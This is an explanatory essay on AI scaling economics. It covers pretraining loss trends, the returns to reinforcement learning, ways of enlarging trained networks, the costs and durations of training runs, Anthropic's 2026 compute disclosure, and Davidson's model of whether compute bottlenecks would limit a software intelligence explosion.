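OpenAI made most of its improvements over nearly three years without much better pretraining. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and attributes almost all the progress in that period, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, to post-training and reasoning.

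The flat part of the curve may be partly a measurement artefact. When OpenAI moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, it changed how its models split text into tokens, and it's unclear whether the published figures account for this. If the new tokens were fewer and longer, each would have been harder to predict, which could have hidden some real improvement. Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the measurement, while thezvi doubts it. The problem affects comparisons with GPT-4 much more than the comparison of GPT-4o with o1 and o3, since all three came after the change.

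Pretraining then began to improve quickly. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) cites the loss curve in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as evidence that pretraining has not reached a limit. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell from 0.902 to 0.761 and the score on Anthropic's index rose from 149 to 176.4. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Fable 5.2, the loss fell from 0.279 to 0.237 and the score rose from 140.5 to 179.4.

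These later gains are therefore much weaker evidence of how far developers can improve an old base model. Post-training took OpenAI from 127 to 149 on the index with almost no change in loss. To reach 176, the company also used much better base models. The old base may not have reached its limit, since a company that can train a better one has little reason to keep working on the old one.

A given drop in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ability either. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by only 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell more than five times as much, by 0.011, but the index rose by 4.8 points. According to 机器之心, METR also found that OpenAI's capability scores had not sped up nearly as much as its pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's interpretation that loss tends to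 put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model that predicts well will reach a certain level of capability after ordinary post-training, and more RL can raise it further.

Kaplan made this argument in response to Pachocki's proposal that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before it blocked o3, even though o3 is more capable. Kaplan expects that companies facing such a limit would apply much more RL to smaller, cheaper base models, and might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, which would be pretraining under another name.

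### Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning

The curves do not show how much of the gain an owner could repeat by adding more computation to RL. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord argues that the returns are poor and that RL helped mainly by teaching models to use long chains of reasoning.

Ord separates two effects of turning a base model into a reasoning model. If both write the same number of tokens, the reasoning model does somewhat better. It can also make good use of a chain of reasoning about 30 times as long, which produced most of the improvement in his example. The early reasoning models needed only about 1 per cent more training computation than their base models, but using 30 times as many tokens made each answer cost 30 times as much.

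Ord judges the returns to more RL from two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One shows how scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose with more RL, and the other shows how they rose with more thinking at inference. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, but the spacing of the marks shows that each axis is logarithmic and covers about a hundredfold increase.

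A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each factor of ten. A hundredfold increase in RL raised it from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points for each factor of ten. Ord rounds this to half the slope. RL then needs twice as many factors of ten to achieve the same improvement, so the required increase in RL is the square of the required increase in inference:

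- a threefold increase in inference is worth about a tenfold increase in RL;
- a hundredfold increase in inference is worth about a 10,000-fold increase in RL.

Without the rounding, a gain of 60 points at 16.5 points per factor of ten would take 3.6 factors of ten, or about 4,300 times as much RL. A later chart for o3 is closer to Ord's figure, showing the score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL, or 15.5 points per factor of ten.

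Ord also checks the rule against finished models. He takes o3 to have had about ten times as much RL as o1, and on OpenAI's charts o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. On tests of programming and science, o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, which would fit the rule if GPT-5 had ten times as much RL as o3. But OpenAI hasn't published how much RL GPT-5 had, so the second comparison depends on assuming part of what it is meant to confirm.

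Poor returns didn't matter much at first because RL was a small part of training. The table shows how much each tenfold increase in RL adds to the training total.

| RL computation as a share of pretraining | Total training computation (pretraining = 1) | Increase in the total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

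Raising spending on post-training from 1 to 10 per cent of the cost of pretraining adds 9 per cent to the total cost of training and, by Ord's rule, cuts the tokens needed for every later answer by two-thirds. That is an excellent deal for a company with many users. Going from 100 to 1,000 per cent brings the same saving in tokens but multiplies the total cost of training by 5.5. A chart from the AI company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached 100 per cent by July 2025, and Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. The 2023 finding that post-training costs under 1 per cent of pretraining no longer holds for models like these.

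Ord then asks how much RL would equal a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took about 100 times as much pretraining. He assumes the extra pretraining is worth about 1,000 times as much inference, citing Jones's work on Hex and Epoch AI's study of training and inference. Squaring that gives a millionfold increase in RL, which he considers out of reach. The result depends heavily on his assumption. In Jones's work, ten times as much training replaced fifteen times as much search. At that rate, 100 times as much pretraining is worth 225 times as much inference, and squaring that gives about a 50,000-fold increase in RL. That would still be impractical for a company that already uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but it is a twentieth of Ord's figure.

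The returns are poor probably because RL gives the model much less to learn from than pretraining does. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on its prediction of every token. In RL, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive a single score for the result. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction.

He concludes that RL is nearing its limit and that developers may have lost the ability to turn more computation into more intelligence. Longer thinking would still raise performance, but every task would require the extra computation again.

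### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agrees with much of this. It accepts that more inference is often a better use of computation than more RL for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking. It adds that RL also lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of inference, including many of METR's long software tasks. Much of this improvement still comes through longer output, partly because bigger tasks take more steps.

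Its main objection to Ord's 10,000-fold figure is that the figure rests on a few points read from charts without numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one study of how RL scales, a newer method improved more than twice as much with each tenfold increase in computation as GRPO, a widely used older method. The study used far less computation than o1 or o3, so the result may not carry over. But Ord's figure is extremely sensitive to the slope. If RL improved scores at three-quarters of the rate of inference instead of half, matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take about 460 times as much RL, rather than 10,000. If the two rates were equal, it would take only 100 times as much.

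Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small share of the budget, and that better and more varied training tasks have probably raised the returns to RL since then. This is plausible but a guess about unpublished work. Neither side has a recent training curve from a leading developer with numbers on its axes.

The objection about cost has better evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath's problems correctly. In December, GPT-5.2 did as well with about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or a little over fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of performance generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would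 cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

Some of this decline may be misleading, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Small distilled models often do better on benchmarks than in real use, and there is probably a size below which a model can't be a good general agent. The decline is a good reason to doubt that expensive thinking will hold back AI for long, but it doesn't make an unchanged model more capable.

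Ord's broader conclusion has held up less well than his estimate. He wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and a few months later OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster. However, his claim was about adding computation with the methods unchanged, and Kaplan credits recent progress mostly to better algorithms. The curves therefore show that developers had other ways to improve their models, but they don't refute Ord on the returns to computation.

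### Enlarging a trained network

Developers can also enlarge a trained network instead of starting from random weights, although the larger network needs more training on ordinary text before it improves. This method falls between post-training and a completely new pretraining run.

Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens described a simple method in *Net2Net* (2015). Suppose one unit in a network produces the value h, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight w. To widen the network, the developers replace the unit with two copies and give each a weight of w/2. The next layer then receives

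(w/2) × h + (w/2) × h = w × h

which is what it received before. To make a transformer deeper, they can insert a layer whose final weights are all zero. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the new one adds nothing at first.

The enlarged network gives the same answers as the old one but takes more computation. It improves only if training puts the new weights to use. Exact copies of a unit would receive the same adjustments in training and remain identical, so developers add a little random noise to make them differ.

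Starting from a smaller network can reduce the training a larger one needs. Du and colleagues, in *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024), made a deeper network by stacking copies of a small one's layers. Their 7-billion-weight model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the same loss that an ordinary one reached after 300 billion, about 35 per cent fewer. The small network had trained only briefly, so the result doesn't show how much a developer would save by enlarging a finished model.

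Even if the saving applied to the example model, doubling its depth would take more than two and a half times the compute of the original pretraining run. The larger model would have about 200 billion weights, and training a network of that size from scratch on 20 trillion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. A 35 per cent saving would reduce that to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A related method, sparse upcycling, turns an ordinary network into a mixture-of-experts model. Developers make several copies of some of its layers, called "experts", add a small component that chooses among them for each token, and continue training. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki et al., 2022) found that these models outperformed the originals after extra training that used about half as much compute as the original pretraining.

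Developers have used these methods in published models, though the well-documented examples were not the most capable systems of their time. Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B in 2023 by joining two overlapping copies of a 32-layer network into one with 48 layers, then continuing its pretraining. Companies with leading closed models seldom disclose how they set the starting weights, so public evidence doesn't show whether they enlarge old models or train new ones from scratch.

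OpenAI's large Dota 2 project shows both the benefit and the drawback of keeping old weights. OpenAI trained its system, OpenAI Five, for ten months while repeatedly changing the network and adapting to new versions of the game. The researchers carried the weights over each time, in a process they called surgery, so that they could keep making progress without starting again. When the design was final, they trained a new network from scratch in two months with about a fifth of the computation, and it won 98 per cent of its games against the old one.

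## What a new training run costs in computation, money and time

A developer who starts again from random weights pays for the whole run again. A short calculation turns the size of a run into money and time:

- chip-hours = FLOP / (FLOP per second per chip × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour
- days = chip-hours / (number of chips × 24)

### From FLOP to dollars and days

A training run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 17 times as much computation as the 100-billion-weight example model needed. According to 机器之心, laws in California and New York use this figure to decide which models count as frontier models. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the run takes about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $140 million, and 100,000 chips would finish it in 29 days. Half as many chips would take 58 days and cost the same. In practice, a bigger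 cluster costs somewhat more per run because its chips spend more time waiting for each other's results.

These inputs are plausible for 2026, though the speed is a little optimistic. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), written for Epoch AI, uses the same formula. Its peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, the figure for Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links between chips. It assumes that developers pay $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and get 15 to 35 per cent of the peak in pretraining, while the example's 4 × 10^14 is about 40 per cent. Chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists the H100's specified speed with them as 1.979 × 10^15.

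The table shows what the same 10^26 FLOP would cost under different assumptions.

| Speed achieved | Chip-hours | Cost at $1.50 an hour | Cost at $2 | Cost at $3 | Days on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of 16-bit peak | 187 million | $281 million | $374 million | $562 million | 78 |
| 35% of 16-bit peak | 80 million | $120 million | $161 million | $241 million | 33 |
| 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 69 million | $104 million | $139 million | $208 million | 29 |
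| 40% of 8-bit peak | 35 million | $53 million | $70 million | $105 million | 15 |

So a figure in FLOP fixes the cost only to within a factor of about ten.

Reinforcement learning (RL) makes the conversion from FLOP to dollars even less certain, because chips run far below their peak speed while the model generates its attempts at tasks. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent of peak for RL in the body of their article and 1 to 10 per cent in its appendix. If half of the 10^26 FLOP goes to RL at 10 per cent of peak and the other half to pretraining at the example's speed, pretraining costs $69 million and RL $281 million, for a total of $350 million. Two models trained with the same total FLOP can therefore differ greatly in cost if one had much more RL.

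DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to check the calculation against a real run. It pretrained the model, which has 37 billion active weights, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 2.66 million H800-hours. The 6 × N × D rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so each chip delivered about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. That is 35 per cent of the chip's peak for 16-bit arithmetic, but DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is higher, so it used a smaller share of the chips' capacity than this suggests. Pretraining took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. Post-training and other steps brought the total to 2.79 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $2 each to reach its well-known figure of $5.6 million.

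### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Companies with leading closed models have seldom said how much computation a model took, so outsiders have had to guess. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that many took far less. The figure covers both pretraining and post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a later clarification by McCandlish.

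At the example's speed and price, each of those models cost less than $140 million to train, though heavy use of RL could have pushed some of them above that.

In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI companies' computing, points out that the word "most" in the statement allows for larger runs for Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. Nesov thinks Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below the threshold and guesses that Fable 5 used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take 208 million chip-hours and cost about $420 million at the example's rates. If that is right, the statement doesn't cover the most capable released Claude models.

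Nesov's own earlier estimate shows how outsiders go wrong. Working partly from what Anthropic seemed to earn on each token it sold, Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models had about 650 billion active weights and about 120 tokens of training text per weight. If r is the number of tokens per weight, the training text has r × N tokens, and the usual rule becomes

training FLOP = 6 × r × N²

This gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to about 450 billion weights and 60 tokens per weight, which gives about 7 × 10^25. Because the formula squares the number of weights, these two modest changes together cut the estimate to about a quarter.

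Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. He also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Anthropic disclosed the figures partly to make an argument about regulation. Since June 2026 it has wanted laws to use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the figures support the case that 10^26 now misses important models.

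The count covers only one training run, so it can leave out computation from other runs that a model depends on. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from the larger Mythos 5. If so, some of Opus 4.8's ability came from computation counted under Mythos 5. The count can also leave out computation used to write training text. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments and synthetic data need so much of it.

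### How earlier forecasts compare

Estimates from 2024 put the cost of the final training run at about $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and about $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, counting electricity and the share of the hardware's working life that each run used up. By then, the cost of the leading runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If costs kept growing at that rate from GPT-4 in 2023, a leading run would cost about $550 million in 2026 and $1.3 billion in 2027.

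Training computation was growing faster than its cost because chips were improving. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used to train leading models was growing about four- to fivefold a year. Outsiders usually put GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Three more years of growth at that pace would have brought the largest runs to between 1.3 × 10^27 and 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

Anthropic's runs are well below that. Most of its 2026 models used less than a tenth of the computation the trend implied, and even Nesov's guess for Fable 5 is about a quarter of the lower figure. These figures cover only one company, and a rival may have trained something much larger.

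The forecast of cost has been more accurate than the forecast of computation. A run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP at $420 million is not far from the forecast $550 million, given how rough both figures are. The billion-dollar run may also still happen by the forecast date. Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov, who had previously expected this run to use about 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, now guesses about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the example's rates, that would take about a billion chip-hours and cost $2.1 billion, though newer chips should reduce both figures.

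### Experiments, staff and hardware

The $140 million in the example pays for one successful run. Before that run starts, the developer has already used a great deal of computing power to find out what to train. Denain and Wu compared these two kinds of spending at three companies, using an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI and stock market listing documents for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

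| Company | Spending on computing for R&D | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the companies never released. These are shares of money, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a big run, with idle time between jobs and time lost to debugging.

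DeepSeek's $5.6 million also covers only the final training run. The company said that the figure left out its earlier research and experiments. If the final run accounted for 10 to 23 per cent of the computing cost of developing V3, the range at these three companies, the total would have been roughly $25 million to $60 million.

Denain and Wu found little evidence in their data that companies can skip many experiments by seeing what worked for others. MiniMax devoted a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did, as would be expected if it had skipped experiments, but Z.ai did not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the video model Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent.

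Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated the computation used to develop each of 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant resources, the computation required doubled every year. AI companies' computing budgets have grown faster. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that spending on computing has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and about fourfold at Anthropic.

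Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the recent rate, it spends the $140 million price of the example run in about 31 hours. That money also pays for answering customers' questions, so it isn't all available for research. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $9.7 billion in total in 2025, of which $4.1 billion went to training models. That $4.1 billion would have paid for 29 such runs. The other $5.6 billion includes staff pay, which Epoch AI could not separate out.

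Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives some direct evidence of how the company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that, during one week that month, safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power for AI research and development, and research led by AI took about 12 per cent. Neither figure separates final training runs from experiments. The second does show that AI systems doing research now use chips that could otherwise be used for training, since running those systems takes inference.

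OpenAI's chip count allows a rough estimate of how much computation it could devote to final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, and that it split its computing power about evenly between R&D and inference that year. If final runs still took a tenth of the R&D half, as in 2024, they would use about 87,000 chips. At the example's speed, those chips could perform about 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, enough for eleven runs of 10^26. OpenAI might prefer two or three larger runs, and the 2024 share may no longer apply, but the estimate shows that a leading company can now readily supply the computing power for a run of this size.

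Counting the full price of the hardware can make the same run look far more expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and the rental price already includes a share of the purchase price. A company that instead bought 100,000 chips for $40,000 each, including servers, networking and buildings, would need $4 billion before it could begin. If the chips lasted four years, the 29-day run would use up 2 per cent of their working life, so the run would cost about $80 million. The $4 billion matters to a newcomer that has no chips and can't rent them.

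Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing fleet had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The example run would need about 76 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $6 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

### Repeating an old model and training a better one

The price of a training run depends on whether the developer wants last year's abilities or new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train now would take about 1.7 × 10^25 next year, and the cost of training it would fall from $140 million to $23 million even if chips got no cheaper.

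Developers mostly use the savings from better algorithms to train more capable systems. Suppose a company wants its effective compute to grow tenfold a year, roughly the recent rate, and better algorithms supply a factor of six. The computation in each new run then has to grow by a factor of 10/6, or about 1.7, each year. If chip prices stay constant, the cost of each new run rises at the same rate, while the cost of training a system to a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of six a year.

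| Years from now | Cost of repeating today's model | Cost of the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | $140 million |
| 1 | $23 million | $233 million |
| 2 | $3.9 million | $389 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million | $648 million |

So the cost of training a system to a given level of ability is falling even as frontier training gets more expensive, and neither trend is evidence against the other. In an earlier forecast, CNAS, an American think tank on security policy, expected rising costs to leave only a few companies at the frontier while the cost of training to any given level fell about a thousandfold in five years. That is about a fourfold fall each year from algorithms and hardware together, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate for algorithms alone.

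The sixfold rate is much less certain than the direction of the trend. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) tested the gains directly by training small models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, then scoring them on ten fairly easy question sets. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better text made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or only 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, repeating today's $140 million model would still cost about $21 million after three years.

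Several differences could explain the gap. Patel and Han studied only pretraining and only public methods, and their largest runs were ten million times smaller than the 10^26 FLOP example. Davidson points out that some algorithms bring most of their gains in large runs. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss those gains. Patel and Han think the main value of better designs was to make very large runs possible, by keeping training from becoming unstable or running out of memory. On the other hand, careful selection of text may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from poorer material. The experiment is a reason not to apply the sixfold rate to every kind of model, but it is weak evidence about how fast costs fall at the frontier.

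Nesov roughly estimates that methods which became available in 2026, after Anthropic had pretrained Fable 5, make training about three times as efficient. If so, training a model of the same standard would now take about 10^26 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26, saving about $280 million at the rates assumed here.

Developers' total spending on computing can keep rising regardless of how much each training run costs. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the leading developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power. For a few years, they can increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of it. After that, their growth will depend on how many chips the industry makes, and spending on AI infrastructure is already close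 to $1 trillion.

### How long a run lasts

A leading company's total chip count no longer determines how long its ordinary training runs take. Finishing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days requires about 32,000 chips at the speed per chip used in the example. Epoch AI's median estimate is that Anthropic was using the equivalent of about 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, so such a run would have occupied less than 3 per cent of them. If Anthropic could have used all of them without losing efficiency, the run would have taken about two and a half days.

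No developer would use all its chips for one training run, because most are busy with customers and experiments, and they are spread across many data centres. The updates to the weights also have to happen one after another. H100-equivalent figures also overstate how much 16-bit training a fleet of newer chips can do, because Epoch AI compares chips by their specified speed with 8-bit numbers. Nesov notes that Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while older chips were only twice as fast.

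The length of training runs has nonetheless stayed within a fairly narrow range. DeepSeek-V3's run took 54 days, just under the two to four months that Erben and colleagues gave as usual for a leading run. Nesov's revised guess for the Opus 4 models is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the equivalent of 25,000 H100s, which implies about 84 days.

Training methods keep getting more efficient, which gives developers a reason not to make runs much longer. A run mostly keeps the design it started with, so a long run uses old methods. Suppose a company has a fixed set of chips and wants the best model it can get in a year. If it starts now and trains for twelve months, it gets twelve months' worth of effective compute, measured against today's methods. If it waits nine months while efficiency rises at a rate of sixfold a year, its methods will be 3.8 times as efficient, and three months of training will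 give it 11.5 months' worth, almost the same result for a quarter of the chip time.

The best length lies between the two. If a run lasts L years and efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the effective compute at the deadline is proportional to

L × g^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 / ln(g). With g at 6, that is 0.56 years, or a little under seven months. If the number of chips a company can use also grows fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending, waiting brings more hardware as well as better methods, so g is 24 and the best length is just under four months. This is only a rough guide, because developers can add chips or change the training text partway through, but it is close to the run lengths they use. Competition pushes developers towards even shorter runs, because a finished model earns money. By the same formula, the best length shrinks as progress speeds up,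 which supports Davidson's expectation that developers would shorten their runs during an explosion.

### What release dates leave out

New models now appear more often than runs of this length would suggest. The table covers released Claude models and three that Anthropic kept for internal use. Its data come from charts that 机器之心 describes.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
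| April | Mythos Preview | 0.250 |
| June | Fable 5 | 0.250 |
| August | Fable 5.1 | 0.248 |
| August | internal model | 0.238 |
| September | Opus 5.5 | 0.243 |
| September | internal model | 0.231 |
| November | internal model | 0.225 |

Mythos Preview and Fable 5 came out about two months apart and have the same loss. They may well share a base model, in which case the second release needed only new post-training. The small improvement in Fable 5.1 could have come from some further pretraining of the same base.

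A change in loss is better evidence of further pretraining than a new model name, because ordinary post-training leaves the loss unchanged. But the change could come from either training a new model from scratch or pretraining old weights further. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI have been pretraining old weights further. He guesses that Fable 5.2, whose loss is 0.237, is Fable 5 with extra pretraining, and that Opus 5.5 comes from a new run with better methods. Nobody outside the company can confirm either guess from the published curve.

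Companies also release models some time after training them. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August, it already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, about the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released later. Outsiders who judge the pace of retraining by release dates would have placed that advance too late.

Training runs can overlap. If a company starts a 90-day run every month, it has three going at once and finishes one each month. At 10^26 FLOP per run, the three together would need about 96,000 chips, or 8 per cent of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Outsiders could not then tell whether a company with monthly releases was retraining from scratch each time or only adding post-training to an old base.

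## Whether retraining is what limits the speed of progress

In 2024, OpenAI spent about a tenth of its computing budget for research and development on final training runs. If those runs had been free, it could have spent about 11 per cent more on everything else, mainly experiments. The cost of final runs was therefore not the main limit on its research. Many of the experiments were also training runs, mostly much smaller ones, so training may still hold back progress, as the sceptics claim, but through these experiments rather than the final runs.

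A long training run also delays progress, whatever it costs. But even if developers could train a frontier model in a day, they would still advance slowly if they were short of something else. The two most likely shortages are data and computing power for experiments.

### More researchers on the same chips

Sceptics about a software intelligence explosion point out that machine learning is an experimental subject. Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they test it, which takes chips. A company that suddenly had a hundred times as many AI researchers would have far more ideas to test on the same chips. Each new discovery would also tend to need more experiments than the last.

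In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson states this objection with a formula that economists use for output from labour and capital. It is called the CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Let L be the amount of research labour, human or AI, K the computing power for experiments, and Y the pace of software progress, all equal to 1 today. Then

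Y = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a, which Davidson sets at 0.5, reflects how much of the work depends on computing power, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labour and computing power can replace each other. When ρ is 1, they are interchangeable. When ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a), and extra labour always helps, though by less and less. When ρ is below 0, progress needs both, and with K fixed at 1 and a at 0.5, no amount of labour can raise the pace above 2^(−1/ρ).

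Suppose ρ is −0.4 and labour rises a hundredfold while the chips stay the same. Then L^ρ is 0.158 and Y is (0.5 + 0.079)^(−2.5), or 3.9, so progress is about four times as fast. Doubling the labour again would add only 9 per cent, whereas doubling the chips would add 80 per cent.

| ρ | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Highest possible pace |
|---|---|---|---|
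| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 10 | 316 | no limit |

The −0.4 comes from a 2014 study of American manufacturing by Oberfield and Raval, which Epoch AI cited against the idea of a software intelligence explosion. Epoch AI thought that even this value would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient, although Davidson couldn't work out how it got the tenfold figure. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the maximum pace of progress between about 2 and 100 times today's.

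Nobody has a good estimate for AI research itself. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to make one from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes their findings as inconclusive.

The formula also slightly overstates the contribution of AI labour, because AI researchers run on chips too, and when hardware is fixed, those chips can't be used for experiments at the same time. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

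### Davidson's replies

Davidson thinks the economic estimates apply poorly to AI research. They are hard to make, and the ratio of labour to capital in the data usually varies only about twofold, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also mostly measure effects within about a year. Over longer periods ρ seems to be closer to 0, perhaps because firms invent ways of working that suit whichever input they have most of. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise their research in this way within days or weeks.

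Manufacturing studies also measure the effect of adding workers, while an intelligence explosion would bring better ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times, which is already above the ceiling of 5.7 for ρ = −0.4, though the sample is very small and the answers are only guesses.

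Davidson's best argument is that researchers need experiments, and computing power is only a means of running them. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so K does not really stay fixed. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter, and that better algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Davidson replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence that researchers can learn from smaller experiments, but it doesn't show what would happen on fixed hardware, since total computing power grew enormously over the same decade.

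He adds that a company can choose whichever kind of research needs the fewest chips, such as building better programs around a model. He also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, after talking to AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited talent. This argument is weaker because a sceptic would dispute those judgements.

Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. For those values, as the table shows, a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress 6 to 10 times as fast, so the exact value hardly matters early on. With 100,000 times the labour, progress is 20 to 316 times as fast. A shortage of experiments would therefore limit how far an explosion went more than how it began. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

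### Whether small experiments are enough

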